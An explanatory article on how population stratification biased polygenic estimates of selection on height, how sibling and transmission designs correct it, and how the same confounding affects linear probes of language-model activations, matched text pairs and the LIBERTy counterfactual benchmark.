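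Leftover stratification explains the difference. GIANT combined people from across Europe in many fairly small studies, and a small study can't estimate ancestry components accurately. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* compared the two sets of estimates at 1,652 variants. The estimates agreed well overall (r² = 0.78), but GIANT's tended to be more positive for alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany. Northern Europeans also have fewer rare mutations for reasons unrelated to height, so the same bias produced a false signal in the singleton density score.

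UK Biobank's advantage came mainly from its more uniform sample. The evidence for selection was missing even when the first team analysed UK Biobank's British participants without correcting for ancestry. When Sohail and colleagues included participants of every ancestry and made no correction, the bias seen in GIANT came back.

The sibling replication had failed for a different reason. A software bug had left stratification in the published estimates, which the sibling design should have removed. One clue was that the evolutionarily older allele seemed to increase height at 1,201 of 1,642 variants, when one would expect about half. In the corrected data it did so at 851 of 1,699, and the evidence for selection disappeared.

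LD score regression had also seemed to support selection. But the first team found that population differences were larger at variants with high LD scores, which can bias the regression's slope. Barton and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether genes or selection contribute to the north-south difference in height.

### How tiny biases add up

GIANT's individual estimates were mostly good, and neither team disputes its significant variants. The problem arose from adding up many slightly biased estimates.

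Let Δ be the difference in a variant's frequency between north and south, and β its real effect. Suppose stratification adds a small bias in proportion to Δ, so that the estimated effect is β + cΔ. The difference between the average scores of the two populations is then

2Σβ̂Δ = 2ΣβΔ + 2cΣΔ²

where β̂ is the estimated effect and each sum runs over all variants. Without selection, the terms of the first sum on the right are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. The terms of the last sum are squares, so they never cancel.

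Suppose there are 1,700 variants, with typical frequency differences of 0.1, typical effects of 0.02 standard deviations of height, and a typical bias of 0.002, a tenth of the real effect. The first sum then contributes a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations in either direction, while the bias contributes 0.68, always in favour of the north. With only 100 variants, each would contribute about 0.04. This is why the false signal was so much larger when researchers included thousands of weakly associated variants.

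The same bias adds only 1% to the variance of the estimated effects, so it would barely affect predictions within one population. A researcher who checked the score only among Britons would not notice the bias.

A probe that sums thousands of coordinates can have the same weakness. Suppose a representation has 4,096 independent coordinates, and each averages 0.05 standard deviations higher or lower in forum posts than in newspaper articles. Guessing the source of a text from one coordinate is right 51% of the time, but guessing from the best weighted sum of all of them is right 95% of the time.

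Now suppose false claims shift every coordinate by the same small amount, in a pattern unrelated to the source. As in the two-source example, 60% of posts and 20% of articles contain false claims. A researcher builds a probe by taking the average activations of texts with false claims and subtracting the average activations of texts without them. Within one source, this probe separates the two kinds of text by 2.95 standard deviations, close to the best possible 3.2. But posts score 1.2 standard deviations higher than articles with the same label.

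Real signal also adds up across coordinates, so the probe is still useful for ranking texts from one source. Comparing its average scores between sources, languages or models would be misleading, as this kind of comparison was for height.

### Inheritance as a natural experiment

A parent has two copies of each stretch of DNA outside the sex chromosomes and passes one of them to each child at random. The parent's ancestry determines which alleles the parent has, but it doesn't affect which copy a child receives.

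The *transmission disequilibrium test* uses this fact directly. Researchers collect people with a disease and their parents, then look at parents who carry two different alleles of a variant. *Genetic Strategies to Detect Genes Involved in Alcoholism and Alcohol-Related Traits* explains that the alleles these parents did not pass on serve as a perfectly matched control group, because they come from the same people. If b parents passed on the first allele and c passed on the second, the test statistic is

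χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

as *Rank-based genome-wide analysis reveals the association of Ryanodine receptor-2 gene variants* sets out. If 65 of 100 such parents passed on the first allele and 35 the second, chi-squared is 9 and the p-value is about 0.003.

Suppose the disease and the first allele are both more common in group A. The study will include many families from group A and many patients who carry the allele. But a group A parent with one copy of each allele still passes on the first allele half of the time, unless that allele or a nearby variant affects the disease. The calculation excludes parents with two copies of the same allele.

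For traits such as height, researchers can use siblings without data from the parents. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, fitted this regression:

trait = β_W (G − Ḡ) + β_B Ḡ + covariates

G is a person's genotype and Ḡ is the average genotype of the siblings in that family. If one sibling has two copies of an allele and the other has one, Ḡ is 1.5 and the deviations are +0.5 and −0.5. The coefficient β_W measures whether the sibling with more copies tends to be taller. Ancestry and anything else a whole family shares can affect only β_B.

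In the example of two groups of 1,000 people, both siblings would belong to the same group. Carriers and non-carriers within a group are equally likely to have the trait, so β_W would be zero. Comparing siblings works even if nobody has recorded the groups or they are too small or too recent for principal components to detect.

### What changes when researchers compare siblings

Howe and colleagues combined data on about 178,000 siblings from 19 studies and examined 25 traits. They estimated the effects of variants in the same people with both an ordinary GWAS and the sibling regression, adjusting for principal components each time. The table shows how much smaller the sibling estimates were.

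| Trait | Shrinkage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 67% | 4% to 130% |
| Age at first birth | 52% | 30% to 75% |
| Depressive symptoms | 50% | 18% to 82% |
| Educational attainment | 47% | 41% to 52% |
| Cognitive ability | 22% | 6% to 37% |
| Ever smoking | 19% | 9% to 30% |
| Height | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation | −9% | −15% to −2% |

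For the other 17 traits, including body mass index (BMI) and blood pressure, there was little evidence of a difference.

Stratification is only one possible cause of shrinkage. Parents' genes can also affect children through the home the parents create, for example if parents with certain variants read more to their children. People also tend to choose partners similar to themselves, which creates correlations between variants that affect the same trait. The sibling regression removes these influences too. Shrinkage for height and education was similar across variants, whereas stratification should affect some variants much more than others. Howe and colleagues therefore suspect that parental effects and choice of partner explain most of the shrinkage for these two traits.

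An estimate can also be sound for one purpose and confounded for another. In comparisons within families, the estimated effects of variants on BMI hardly shrank, but the genetic correlation between BMI and education fell from −0.32 to −0.05.

The sibling data also gave some renewed evidence for selection on height in Britain. The correlation between the singleton density score and the strength of association was 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020), compared with 0.078 in GIANT. Sohail and colleagues had found a similar small signal among the most significant variants. Some selection for height within Britain seems likely, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the original studies reported. This result does not support the claim about northern and southern Europe.

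### Do more components help within families?

If principal components remove confounding from a polygenic score, adjusting for more of them should make the score lose less accuracy among siblings. Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert (2026), in *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, tested this in UK Biobank. They took pairs in which one person had a disease and the other did not, and counted how often the person with the disease had the higher score, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

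They defined *attenuation* as the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears when the pairs are siblings instead of unrelated people. For education, which they converted to a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy without any components was 59.8% for unrelated pairs and 53.5% for siblings, an attenuation of 64%.

| Outcome | No components | 16 components | 16 components and a mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
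| Coronary artery disease | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 34% | 23% | 25% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Educational attainment | 64% | 60% | 61% |

Attenuation was lower with 16 components than with none for these four outcomes. But it rose and fell irregularly as Kelly and colleagues added components, and a statistical test showed no difference between the three methods in how much accuracy they lost among siblings. The LD score regression intercept fell for most outcomes, and by a large amount for education. A better intercept therefore doesn't guarantee a score that works within families.

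The study can't rule out a modest benefit. For coronary artery disease, with 3,756 sibling pairs, each attenuation figure has a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points. The differences between methods are somewhat more certain, because the methods share the same pairs. Prostate cancer had only 147 sibling pairs, too few to be informative. Even a perfect correction would leave some attenuation, because siblings share about half of their variable DNA and so have more similar scores than strangers do.

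That similarity also makes sibling estimates less precise. Many sibling pairs inherit the same alleles of a variant, and those pairs provide no information about its effect. Howe and colleagues used variants to estimate how height affects systolic blood pressure, applying both methods to the same people. The 95% confidence interval was 0.54 mmHg wide with the ordinary method and 0.94 mmHg wide with the sibling method, which would need about three times as many people to be equally precise. Large samples of siblings are also rare, so Howe and colleagues still recommend using unrelated people to discover variants and to predict traits, such as cholesterol, that showed little shrinkage.

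### Matched pairs of texts

The closest equivalent for a probe is a *matched pair*, two texts that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France". The researcher subtracts the true version's activations from the false version's and fits the probe to these differences.

Take again the representation whose first coordinate marks false claims and whose second marks forum posts.

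| Source of the pair | False version | True version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Newspaper article | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The source cancels in every pair, so it doesn't matter how many pairs come from each source. The feature that may respond to informal spelling also cancels. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" doesn't change the spelling style, so the feature has the same value in both versions, and a probe fitted to the differences would give it no weight.

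The researcher doesn't need a source label, or even a list of possible confounders. The effects of topic, author, language and prompt template cancel if the two versions share these features and the effects are additive in the activations. The effects may not cancel fully if the network represents false claims differently in posts and articles. The average difference then mixes the two representations in proportion to the number of pairs from each source.

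For a probe based on average differences, pairing helps only through the choice of texts, because the average of the paired differences equals the average of all false versions minus the average of all true versions. Each source now contains as many false claims as true ones, which removes the confounding. Other probes, such as logistic regression, can also benefit from subtracting within pairs, which removes variation between topics that would otherwise act as noise.

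Matched texts can increase precision, whereas sibling comparisons reduce it because siblings often have the same allele. Every matched pair differs in the concept by design, and its two texts share a topic and style. Suppose topic and style account for 90% of an activation's variance among texts with the same label. The difference between two unrelated texts then has ten times the variance of the difference within a pair. An estimate from pairs would need only a tenth as many texts, but someone would have to write the matched texts.

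Researchers also have to use the pairs from the start. Some of the height studies picked variants from GIANT and then re-estimated their effects in siblings. Variants whose bias and real effect point in the same direction are more likely to be selected, so the chosen set can still be biased toward predicting greater height in northern populations, even if the new estimates are perfect. Similarly, a researcher who picks learned features from confounded texts and then refits their weights on matched pairs may keep some of the confounding.

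### The signature of an edit

Sibling comparisons are reliable because inheritance is random, and texts have no equivalent. A person or a language model has to write the second version of each text, and the edit may introduce other differences. If the writer makes statements false by adding "not", the word appears in every false version and in no true one. Comparing the two versions doesn't remove its effect, so a probe can classify every pair correctly by detecting negation.

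A consistent edit can be worse than the confounding the pairs were meant to remove. In the two-source example, knowing the source gave 70% accuracy, while knowing the edit gives 100%. The probe built from 16 matched prompt pairs to detect evaluation awareness had this weakness, because its test-like prompts all mentioned a benchmark or a test. Noël's experiments with 36 pairs of wordings showed how much the choice of wording can change a probe's direction.

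Editing some statements from true to false and others from false to true removes part of the problem. Suppose a model's rewriting shifts the activations by e, and the change from true to false shifts them by a. If all the originals are true and all the edited versions are false, the average difference (false minus true) is a + e. If half of the originals are false and the model makes those true, the average difference is a, because e is added in half of the pairs and subtracted in the other half. This works only for traces that every edit leaves, such as smoother prose. If the model adds "not" to make statements false and removes it to make them true, the word still predicts the label.

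A placebo edit can reveal some of the remaining confounding. The researcher asks the same model to rewrite texts without changing the concept, then checks whether the probe's scores change. If they do, the probe is responding to the rewriting. Devbunova's academic rewrites of user requests were a similar test. They kept the layout and hardly changed the probe's classifications, which suggested that the probe wasn't relying on tone.

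For a concept such as truth, a classifier that sees only the words should also be unable to tell which version is false, except by using what it knows about the facts. This is a form of the exchangeability that Braun required of suspect and reference questions. The check is less useful for sentiment, since the words are supposed to reveal it.

### LIBERTy and generated counterfactuals

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of text pairs by controlling how both versions are produced. Its three sets of texts are interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. For each set, they wrote equations that specify how concepts affect one another. In the interviews, for example, a nurse's gender and race influence which department the nurse works in.

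They generated each pair in three steps:

1. They drew random values for the concepts, a set of personal details and a template for the text. GPT-4o then wrote the text from these inputs, with its own randomness switched off.
2. They changed one concept and recalculated every concept that depends on it, keeping the original random draws.
3. GPT-4o wrote a second text from the new values, with the same personal details and template.

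This produced between 932 and 1,317 pairs per set. Human annotators rated how plausibly the same person could have written both texts if the concept had been different, and the pairs averaged 4.4 out of 5.

These pairs are better suited to measuring the overall effect of a change on a model's output than to fitting a probe. In one published example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatric care to intensive care, because gender influences department in the equations. The first version also called the nurse James, while the second gave no name. A probe for gender trained on many such pairs could learn to detect the department or the presence of a name instead. A researcher should let the department change when measuring gender's overall effect on the output, but hold it fixed when testing whether a representation encodes gender.

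LIBERTy addresses the second question by measuring how much a model's prediction changes between the two texts, then testing whether explanation methods can estimate that change from the first text alone. The table shows results on the symptom descriptions, the only set on which Toker and colleagues tested the linear eraser LEACE. A perfect estimate has an error of zero. Ordering is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a prediction. Guessing would give about 0.5.

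| Method | Error | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar texts, using an encoder trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Find texts with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Find similar texts, using general sentence embeddings | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Erase the concept with LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.67 | 0.36 |

LEACE ordered the effects no better than guessing, and much worse than the method of finding real texts with the desired concept value. The comparison is slightly uneven because the LEACE figures average over three models and the others over five. LEACE did somewhat better at ranking symptoms by their overall effect on one model, where it identified two of the three most important ones.

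This poor score is weak evidence against using erasure to correct confounded probes, because the benchmark tests something LEACE wasn't designed to do. Erasing information about headaches from a representation makes it uninformative about whether the patient has one, which is different from representing a patient who has none. The symptoms in these texts also share a cause, the disease, so erasing one symptom probably removes information about the others. The score does suggest that researchers shouldn't use the change in a model's output after erasure to estimate the effect of changing the concept itself.

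The poor result for edited texts matters more for anyone planning to generate matched pairs. On CEBaB, an older benchmark of restaurant reviews edited by hand, edits by language models did better than searches for similar texts. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to people and models both changing as few words as possible. Models could therefore do well on CEBaB by editing as people do, while on LIBERTy they have to work out what else would change. In a comparison on the job applications, asking the model to keep all other concepts fixed lowered the error only from 0.59 to 0.54.

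The signature of the edit may also have contributed to the error. GPT-4o wrote all the texts in the benchmark, but Gemini 1.5 Pro made the edits, so an edited text differed from its original in both concept and writer. The texts found by searching all came from GPT-4o. Toker and colleagues did not separate these explanations. A placebo edit, in which Gemini rewrites a text without changing any concept, would show how much of the error comes from the change of writer.
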